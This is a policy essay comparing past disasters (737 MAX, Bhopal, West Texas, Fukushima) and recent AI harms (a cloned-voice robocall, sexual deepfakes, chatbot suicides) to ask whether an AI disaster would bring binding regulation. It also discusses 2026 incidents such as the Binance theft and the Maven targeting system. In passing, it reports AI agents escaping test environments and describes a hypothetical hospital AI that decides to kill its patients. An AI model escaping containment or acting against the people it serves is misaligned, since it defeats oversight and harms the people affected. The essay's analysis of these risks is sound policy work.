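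The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes differ in that both happened abroad and few of the victims were American. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157, eight of them American. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had allowed Boeing employees to approve much of the design on the agency's behalf, a practice called delegation.

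Nobody had a popular reform bill waiting this time. Government auditors had criticised the FAA's supervision of delegation, but about three weeks before the first crash Congress passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate more. The reform came out of the investigations after the crashes, especially an 18-month inquiry by the House transportation committee, which obtained embarrassing internal messages from Boeing. Victims' families, including relatives of some of the Americans killed, pressed for a strong bill throughout.

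Congress included the resulting law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in a huge year-end spending bill that President Trump signed on December 27, 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA full information about safety-critical systems of this kind. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. Congress still let Boeing inspect its own work, but under tighter supervision, because government inspectors would have needed expertise that the FAA didn't have.

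The Boeing 737 MAX case should encourage people who want AI regulation but have no finished bill, since Congress can write one after a disaster. The case had unusual advantages, though. Investigators recovered flight recorders from both planes, one identifiable company had designed the software, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for over a year and a half. Boeing also had a strong commercial interest in settling the matter.

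### Bhopal, Institute and the chemical safety laws

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Union Carbide also made the chemical at Institute, West Virginia. The company stopped production there, installed new safety equipment and started again the following spring. On August 11, 1985, a cloud of another pesticide ingredient escaped from the Institute plant and sent about 135 people to the hospital, but nobody died.

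The Institute leak would probably have been a regional news story on its own. But it came eight months after Bhopal, at a plant the same company had already improved, and it made it much harder to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries.

Labour unions and environmental groups had already campaigned for years for "right-to-know" laws, which make companies disclose the hazardous substances they use, and several states and cities had passed them. Congress attached a national version to a bill renewing Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and President Reagan signed it on October 17, 1986. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires local committees to plan for chemical emergencies. Companies must tell officials what hazardous chemicals they store, report dangerous releases immediately and, in many industries, publish their toxic emissions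 every year.

A plant could comply with the 1986 act without making its process any safer. California's SB 53 is similar, since it also works mainly by making companies disclose what they are doing.

Rules on prevention came four years later, after further deaths. An explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989, while Congress was working on a large bill about smog, acid rain and toxic air pollution. The Clean Air Act Amendments, signed in November 1990, included a section on chemical accidents. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that this section required any facility holding more than a set amount of a listed substance to prepare a risk management plan. The plan had to include a hazard assessment, an accident history, a prevention programme and an emergency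 response programme. Congress told the EPA to write the detailed rules by November 1993. It also ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a matching standard to protect workers, and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

OSHA published its standard in 1992. The EPA missed its deadline and published the main rule in 1996, then gave facilities three years to comply. Someone judging the law by how companies had changed by 1993 would have thought it a failure.

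It is hard to say how much of the 1990 section Congress would have passed without Bhopal. But both laws addressed questions that the disaster had raised. The first dealt with whether people living near a plant knew what was inside, and the second with whether anyone was making the owner prevent a leak.

### West, Texas, and a rule that four administrations rewrote

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertiliser company in the small town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders, injured more than 260 and wrecked homes, schools and a nursing home. The 1990 law should have made such an accident less likely, but the EPA's list of regulated substances did not include ammonium nitrate, so the company's risk management plan covered only another chemical on the site.

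Congress held hearings but passed no law on chemical accidents. It renewed an antiterrorism programme for chemical plants in 2014, then let it lapse in 2023. In August 2013 President Obama signed an executive order telling agencies to modernise their chemical safety rules, according to EPA's *Final Amendments to the Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*. The EPA could modernise its rules without a new law because the 1990 act already gave it the authority.

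The EPA finished the rule on January 13, 2017, a week before Obama left office. It required some manufacturers to analyse whether they could use safer technology. It also required outside audits in some circumstances, better coordination with local emergency services, and more information for the public. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, most companies wouldn't have to comply with these provisions until 2021 or 2022. The rule still didn't add ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated chemicals.

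Trade associations and eleven states, including Louisiana and Texas, petitioned the new administration to reconsider the rule. The EPA delayed it for 90 days and then for another 20 months. A federal appeals court struck down the longer delay in August 2018, but in December 2019 the EPA rescinded most of the new accident-prevention requirements before companies had to comply with them. The agency described them as "burdensome, costly, unnecessary amendments" in an announcement, EPA (2019).

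In March 2024, the Biden administration published a rule that restored many of the requirements and added others. It gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of them and until May 2028 to update their risk management plans. Industry groups and several states sued. The American Chemistry Council's *ACC Calls on EPA to Change Course on Problematic Changes to RMP* argued that the disclosure provisions could help someone planning an attack, and that the EPA's own data showed incidents at only a small percentage of regulated facilities. The first objection is reasonable, and the EPA could deal with it by limiting what companies disclose. The second is weaker than it seems, because a low number of incidents reveals little about the risk of a very rare, very large one.

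In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. Existing chemical plants and refineries would no longer have to analyse safer technologies, and the EPA would either abolish outside audits or require them only at facilities with two reportable accidents in five years. The EPA estimates that the changes would save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because they would not have to install safer technology. It argues that it has no specific data showing that the requirements it wants to remove would reduce accidents, but those requirements have never applied for long enough to produce such data.

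Over Memorial Day weekend in 2026, a chemical tank in greater Los Angeles threatened to explode, and 50,000 residents had to evacuate, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026), a commentary opposing the rollback. The EPA did not drop its proposal to roll back the 2024 rule. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane still expected a final rule by the end of the year, according to its *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The 2024 rule remains law until a new one replaces it, but its main deadlines have not yet arrived. Lawsuits may not settle the matter either. Every version of the rule has been challenged in court, and most of the cases are pending but dormant, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

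More than 13 years after the West explosion, the main prevention measures that the government adopted in response have yet to bind anyone. All four rewrites of the rules used the same section of the 1990 act, under which an administration can strengthen the rules without asking Congress and the next can weaken them in the same way. No administration can abolish the basic duty to prepare a risk management plan on its own, because Congress wrote that duty into the statute.

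The disaster also stopped being the stated reason for the rule. The 2017 rule came from an executive order on chemical safety issued after the West disaster, but the EPA traces the 2024 rule to an order on climate change and public health. By then the rule was part of one party's environmental programme, and the other party treated it as such.

### Fukushima and the orders of 2012

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. More than twenty American reactors had the same basic containment design, which raised the question of whether they too would melt down if they lost all electric power for days.

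The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force within weeks, and the task force made twelve recommendations by July. On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the commission issued three orders. They required every plant to have equipment and procedures for keeping its fuel cool through a long loss of power, and to install better instruments for monitoring its pools of spent fuel. Plants with containment designs like Fukushima's also needed more reliable vents. The nuclear industry itself had proposed much of the detail on emergency equipment, including portable pumps and generators kept at the plants and in two national depots.

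These orders were binding regulation. The commission licenses every commercial reactor and can shut one down, and it had used the same powers after Three Mile Island. Some members of Congress introduced safety bills but struggled to explain why a new law was necessary when the regulator was already acting, and none of the bills became law. The significant nuclear laws that Congress passed afterwards, in 2019 and 2024, were mainly meant to make licensing reactors quicker and cheaper.

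The commission's critics can fairly say that leaving the work to a regulator had a drawback. When the NRC turned its orders into a permanent rule in 2019, a 3–2 majority removed a staff proposal that would have required plants to protect the new equipment against the flood and earthquake risks shown in updated estimates. A statute could have required that protection, but it's also quite possible that Congress would have taken much longer and produced something weaker than the orders, or nothing at all.

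### What separates the cases

The table compares the conditions that people usually give for a disaster leading to a statute.

| Event | Deaths in the US | Cause | Could the regulator already act? | Proposal ready? | Organised survivors? | Main federal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 | Several, including weak traffic control | Not over military flights | In preparation | No | 1958 statute |
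| September 11, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Hijackers; weak security | Partly | Yes | Not yet | 2001 statute |
| Colgan Air, 2009 | 50 | Pilot error | Yes, but slowly | Mostly | Yes | 2010 statute |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | None | Software and its approval | Partly | No | Yes | 2020 statute |
| Bhopal and Institute, 1984–85 | None | Leaks at one company's plants | Only in part | Yes, from states and cities | Mainly unions and campaigners | 1986 statute; provisions of 1990 statute |
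| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 | Fire of disputed origin | Yes | In part | Mainly campaigners | Executive order and EPA rules |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None | Earthquake and tsunami | Yes | Within months | No | NRC orders and a rule |

Deaths in the United States clearly make a statute more likely, but they don't determine whether one follows. The explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people and led to no statute, while the 737 MAX crashes and Bhopal led to statutes although all the deaths happened abroad. In both cases an American company was responsible and was selling the same aircraft, or making the same chemical, in the United States. No statute followed Fukushima, although an American company had designed the reactors.

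A clear cause matters mainly because it gives legislators someone to hold responsible. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had deliberately started the fire at West, though other experts disputed this. The announcement let the industry describe the explosion as a crime, although a safer building would have protected the town against arson as well as accidents. Congress can legislate without a clear explanation, as it did after the Grand Canyon collision. The official report on that collision listed several possible reasons why the pilots had not seen each other, including clouds and sightseeing, and made no recommendations.

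The laws did not always address the causes of the disasters. Making airport screeners federal employees did not in itself change the rules on small knives, and both Colgan pilots had enough flight hours to meet the later 1,500-hour requirement. Legislators in a hurry took up complaints they already knew about. An AI disaster could easily lead legislators to pass an existing bill on testing or liability, even if the disaster exposed a different problem.

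Every one of these industries already had at least one regulator, but the regulators differed in whether they had the legal power to do what people were demanding and whether Congress trusted them to do it. No civilian agency could take control of military flights in 1956. The FAA could have written better rest rules before Colgan, but it had failed to for so long that Congress ordered it to. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA was itself among those accused. The NRC had ample power and used it about a year after the tsunami, which left supporters of a new law with little to ask for. The EPA also had the power it needed after West, which may have made it easier for Congress to leave the problem alone, even though the EPA took nearly four years to finish its rule.

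Organised survivors seem to matter most when a disaster is too small to hold national attention. Congress needed no reminder of September 11 in October 2001, but attention to the Colgan crash might have faded within months if the families had stopped lobbying. Organised survivors also defend the law later on. Environmental groups and nearby communities defended the West rule in court, but they faced a well-funded industry and had no comparable group of bereaved families whom legislators from both parties were afraid to disappoint.

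A larger bill that can carry a safety measure also helps, though the usual list of factors leaves it out. Four of the six statutes here passed as part of one: the Superfund renewal, the Clean Air Act amendments, the FAA extension and the 2020 spending bill. The 1958 and 2001 acts passed on their own. Members could therefore vote for a safety measure without using scarce floor time, and opponents would have had to block something else that many people wanted. Divided government, which returns in January, was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Five of the six statutes became law when neither party controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress.

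No federal regulator has powers over frontier AI like those the NRC has over nuclear power. After a serious AI disaster, the president could stretch existing authority, as the administration did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic, but no agency could order every developer to change how it tests its models. A statute is therefore more necessary than it was after Fukushima. Congress would also have to agree on who should regulate. It settled that question in 1958 only after two more collisions, and the same question was the other main dispute in the 2001 negotiations.

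## AI harms that have already led to binding rules

A few narrow AI harms have already led to law: a faked voice in an election, sexual deepfakes, and the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In each case, a public body adopted a binding rule within two years.

### A cloned voice and an old telephone law

On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with commercial AI software, told them to save their vote for November. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already banned most robocalls with an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient had agreed to them, and it lets recipients sue for $500 to $1,500 a call.

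The commission could move so fast because it only had to interpret a law that Congress had passed 33 years earlier. It had also asked for comments on AI and robocalls in November 2023, before the calls were made, and 26 state attorneys general had endorsed the interpretation it eventually adopted. When it ruled, the public did not yet know that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had ordered the calls. Kramer later said he had wanted to show why AI needed regulation.

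He got a small amount of it, since the ruling covers only phone calls. The Federal Election Commission declined that September to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two broader California laws on election deepfakes. The ruling is also less secure than a statute, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial judges don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 act. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but for falsifying the caller ID, under a different law.

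### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or pornographic images of real people, had circulated since 2017 without leading to a federal law. Most of the victims were adult women. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had passed around AI-made nude images of their female classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes what followed. One parent wrote to the others, and together they pressed the school for a better response. The police investigated but had no images. A 14-year-old student, who said that more than 30 girls were affected, started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to ask for a law. The Justice Department maintained that existing child pornography law covered such AI-made images, but it couldn't point to any prosecutions for them.

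That same month a boy in Aledo, Texas, made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, also 14, and several of her friends. Some of the images stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X, where one of them got about 47 million views.

Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, 19 months after the Westfield story broke. Anyone who publishes real or AI-made intimate images without the person's consent can now go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The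 Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

Legislators could draw on existing state laws. Nearly every state already punished people for sharing real intimate images without consent, and many had extended their laws to deepfakes. Meta, Google, Snap and Melania Trump supported the bill. Its main critics, civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful material too. The objection is serious, since the act doesn't penalise false takedown requests, but few members of Congress wanted to justify opposing the bill to Berry's family.

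The act mainly targets people who post the images. Just before it became law, Richards and colleagues criticized lawmakers for focusing on perpetrators and overlooking how social media companies help hide them. The 48-hour rule partly addresses that criticism, but the act imposes no new duties on the companies that make the image generators.

In January 2026, days after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had flooded X with sexualised pictures of real women, the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would let victims sue over such images. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the House still had not taken up the bill in mid-November, when Paris Hilton and other campaigners urged it to at a press conference.

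### Chatbot suicides, SB 243 and the GUARD Act

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

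By then California was close to passing SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots that State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January 2025 and Garcia had supported. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from showing them sexual images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right they don't have under SB 53, the state's frontier law.

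On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the product could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. He objected that it might amount to a total ban for minors. The parents' testimony helped get SB 243 passed, but late amendments had weakened it, and some child-safety groups had withdrawn their support as a result.

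On October 28, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act, which is closer to the vetoed bill. It would ban AI companions for minors, make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would voluntarily stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters.

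On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0, with bereaved parents in the room. Hawley described a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" and demanded that the majority leader, John Thune, hold a floor vote, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed teens to self-harm*. As of December 2026, the bill is still not law. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page, *GUARD Act*, is its placement on the Senate calendar on May 11. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

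The objections have some merit. A company can't keep minors out unless it checks everyone's age. Roll Call reported that the trade group NetChoice told the committee this would force AI companies to store sensitive documents that criminals could steal. Civil liberties and privacy groups also think the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions*. If the bill passes, a First Amendment lawsuit is almost certain.

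Other chatbot rules are stalled by a disagreement between the House and Senate. On June 29, 2026, the House passed a children's online safety package that combined 12 measures, including one on chatbots. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The chambers disagree mainly about social media, especially whether platforms should have a general legal duty to take care not to harm minors. Hardly anyone in either chamber opposes the chatbot provisions themselves, but they are in the same bills as the disputed social media rules.

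State legislatures have been busier, with nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees this as a moral panic in which legislators are reusing age checks and bans that had already failed on social media. Technology companies sometimes try to shape these bills rather than block them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

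### What the cases had in common

| Harm | National attention began | Rule | Time taken | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call | January 2024 | FCC ruling, February 2024 | 18 days | Callers |
| Sexual deepfakes | October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months | People who post images; platforms |
| Chatbot suicides | October 2024 | California SB 243, October 2025 | 12 months | Companies that run companion chatbots |
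| Chatbot suicides | October 2024 | GUARD Act | Not passed after 25 months | AI companies |

Legislators could meet people harmed by deepfakes and chatbots. The robocall's victims were thousands of voters with little reason to organise, but it impersonated the president, and any politician could imagine being impersonated too.

The robocall and the deepfakes had obviously caused harm, but it was much less clear that chatbots had caused the suicides. OpenAI argued in court that Raine had misused ChatGPT, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The parents did have transcripts, so they could read out exactly what the chatbot had written to their child and when. Most victims of a faulty product don't have evidence that good. Legislators acted before a court had decided whether the messages had caused the deaths.

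Organised opposition seems to explain much of why some measures moved faster than others. Nobody lobbied to protect fake presidential phone calls, and the largest platforms had endorsed the Take It Down Act. The GUARD Act has support from grieving families, sponsors from both parties and a unanimous committee vote, but it would restrict what AI companies can sell, and the industry has fought it.

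An existing legal power or a tested state law also helped. The FCC could use the 1991 act, and Congress could draw on state laws about intimate images. SB 243 was an early state law, so current state bills can copy it. But a good model isn't enough, since Congress could have copied SB 243 at any time in the past year and hasn't.

### Do incidents predict AI rules?

There isn't much research on how AI harms lead to binding rules, but Giampiero Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence: The Role of Incidents in the Path to AI Regulation* (2023) addresses the question directly. Richards and colleagues cite it among several studies that criticise AI incident databases for relying on news stories, which rarely give enough detail to show what went wrong inside a system. A legislature that learns about a failure from the news can easily ban the result, such as a fake nude, but it will struggle to write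 a rule about the design or testing that allowed it.

Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. Its editors had tagged some reports as responses to an incident. The editors were looking for official statements from the companies responsible, but most of the reports they tagged were something else, such as reactions from victims and legislators. Nobody knew who had built or used the system in 9.4% of all incidents, compared with 29% of those with a tagged response. One known organisation had both built and used the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Most of the anonymous cases involved deepfakes, and the researchers think victims and their supporters demanded new laws because they had nobody to hold accountable under the old ones.

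The result is surprising because a known culprit should make a law more likely, as it apparently did after the Boeing crashes. But it rests on just 48 incidents with responses, 14 of them anonymous, and a few editors decided what to add and how to tag it. The chatbot cases are also evidence against it, since everybody knew which companies were involved. A cautious reading is that people ask for a law when existing law offers them no remedy, whether or not they know whom to blame.

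Counting incidents is unlikely to settle the matter. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a rising number of reports can mean more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. They also cite a blog post on the incident database's website that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, they note, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale, which suggests that a striking claim can reach the public without reliable measurement behind it.

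The same database held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and only a handful have led to a binding rule. Many were trivial, but Richards and colleagues found almost no response even in cases where government use of AI had harmed the public. These included wrongful arrests, in which the victims were identifiable and the harm was plain.

### How far this reaches frontier AI

Rules on frontier models lack most of these advantages. Nobody can testify about a disaster that testing prevented, and no agency has an old statute it could extend to model testing, as the FCC did for robocalls that use AI-generated voices. The largest developers would bear the cost of the rules and can afford to fight them, as the industry has fought the GUARD Act.

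Federal AI bills made little progress in September 2026, even after containment failures that summer in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three broader AI proposals, one of them by Hawley, and said no vote was scheduled on any of them. Later that month, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

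State frontier AI laws are an exception. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before the chatbot law, SB 243, even though no bereaved families had campaigned for SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with their own frontier laws. Such a law can therefore pass without victims, at least where it mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. The chatbot cases suggest that victims can speed up a bill, but not that they can get a strong one past industry opposition.

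Some frontier harms would look more like the earlier cases. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, there would be identifiable victims, bereaved families and probably logs of what the agent had done. Based on this record, Congress might well pass a law, but probably one about AI agents and hospitals, with penalties for whoever had deployed the agent. The Take It Down Act placed no obligations on the makers of image generators, and a hospital law could likewise place none on model developers.

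A popular bill about victims can carry provisions that its supporters never asked for. In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that would combine her children's safety bill with provisions to preempt some state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Depending on which laws the package preempted, a vote to protect children from social media could also remove state rules on AI.

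## Would an AI disaster bring regulation? The argument premise by premise

Writers on AI safety call a disaster, or sometimes only a scare, a "warning shot" if it alarms people while they can still act. Many of them doubt that Congress will do much without one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in summer 2026 that people in the field worry it will take "some kind of Chernobyl accident", though she hoped it wouldn't (Grabien, *Fmr. OpenAI Member Helen Toner on AI Regulation from Congress*).

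Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, considers it callous to hope for a disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she also argues that the hope rests on a mistake about how disasters turn into rules. The argument she is attacking has six premises:

1. A serious disaster happens early enough to matter, and the country is still in a state to pass laws.
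2. The public and officials conclude that AI caused it, a judgement called attribution.
3. Attention lasts as long as Congress needs.
4. Somebody has a suitable proposal ready.
5. Opponents give way.
6. The law that passes binds companies and addresses the cause.

The conclusion depends on all six premises, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each has an 80% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have, the chance that all six come true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each it is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a terrible enough disaster would raise several of them together.

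### A survivable disaster, in time

Today's AI systems do some difficult work well but make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't, so accidents seem likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives this unevenness as one reason to expect more warnings than early writers on AI safety expected. The post appeared on the EA Forum, which hosts much of this debate along with a related site, LessWrong. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie guessed that there would be between zero and ten warning shots.

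Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, expect any clear disaster to come from a much weaker AI. They reason in *Will there be warning shots?* that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people the chance to stop it. The public could dismiss a disaster caused by a weaker AI as a fault in one product.

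In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that there may be no moderate disaster to learn from, because once safeguards stop casual misuse, the first people to get past them may be patient and well funded, and may do enormous damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, adds that a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while barely slowing the companies that build it.

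Most of these writers ask whether a disaster would save humanity from superintelligence. A disaster could lead to a binding law much more easily. Congress could, for example, require tests of powerful models after an accident with a weak one. Leicht also conceded that open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, might make smaller harms common again. By autumn 2026 criminals were using cheap open models in ordinary cyberattacks. A moderate disaster therefore seems fairly likely, though it could easily come too late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

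### Whether people would blame AI

The best case for attribution comes from a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, lc, in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022). The writer David Chapman had pointed out that COVID killed millions of people and governments still did little to prepare for the next pandemic. lc replies that a pandemic looks like a natural event, so nobody in particular seems guilty. No one has conclusively shown that the Three Mile Island accident killed anyone, but there was an industry to blame, and in lc's account regulation then made new reactors uneconomic.

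In lc's imagined disaster, a large technology company sells an AI agent, customers install it in household devices and critical infrastructure, and it kills many people. Everybody would know which company sold it. The company would shut down its AI research, and Congress would create a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration.

Elmore imagines a much less clear disaster, in which an AI that runs intensive-care machines decides that its patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. Lawyers choose whichever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people believe a different explanation or have stopped following the story, and the rest may start arguing about end-of-life care.

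Blame for a pandemic would be even harder to assign. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that scientists still dispute where COVID came from, and that a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign that AI was used. An AI developer's records could help, but a careful attacker would divide the work among several accounts and models, and a developer that found the evidence might hide it.

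AI's role is easier to trace in cyberattacks. The same post cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which the speed of the code changes revealed that AI was involved, and a 2025 campaign in which Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool. It also notes that AI doesn't have to be the real cause, as long as people believe it is. Leicht recommends that policy groups invest in finding out quickly whether AI was involved, because the chance to legislate comes when the harm happens, not when a commission reports years later. This is good advice, and harms in 2026 have already tested it.

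### Three tests from 2026

On about October 29, 2026, hackers stole roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attack began in June, according to Binance's account as reported in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). An employee who wanted to try "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain instructions, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets.

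They then approached another engineer through a genuine job site, held sham interviews and sent an "assignment" containing malicious code. In October they used that engineer's computer to take over one of Binance's internal AI tools. AI was involved first as a lure and later as a way to gain access, but most of the work in between was ordinary fraud.

The FBI blamed North Korea in an alert that Saturday, two days after the theft (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Binance published its account of the AI tool the following Tuesday, after the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea. Some people did try to make the theft a story about AI. Eric Schiffer, a cybersecurity commentator, had warned of a "bloodbath of AI hacking" the day after the theft (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).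 Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking "so much easier", and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) predicted that his remarks would soon come up in legislative hearings.

Ori Segal, a security executive, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He argued that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, which the attackers could hijack, and that they needed no AI for the other steps. His reading fits Binance's account better. It also suggests a rule about how companies secure their AI tools rather than how developers test models.

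The government's first response included no new rule of either kind. Federal agencies urged cryptocurrency firms to block the stolen money (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Five days after the theft, the industry was still pressing Washington to loosen its rules (PYMNTS, 2026, *Crypto Lobbies for Looser Rules as Stolen Billions Disappear*).

The second case did much more human harm. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there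 is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. It carried out the strike and holds the evidence, so it can leave the question open for as long as Congress allows.

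Even a finding against Maven might do little to bring about AI regulation. The victims were foreign. So were most of those killed in the 737 MAX crashes, but Americans also flew on that aircraft, and they don't worry that Maven will target their children's schools. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls a backlash over military targeting "quite a stretch" because the armed forces gain so much from it. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use Maven, and language models have made targeting about five times faster. The post discusses Maven without mentioning Minab, and the deaths of 120 children are a more obvious harm than it allowed for, but its prediction has held so far.

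Officials linked the autumn wave of cyberattacks to AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

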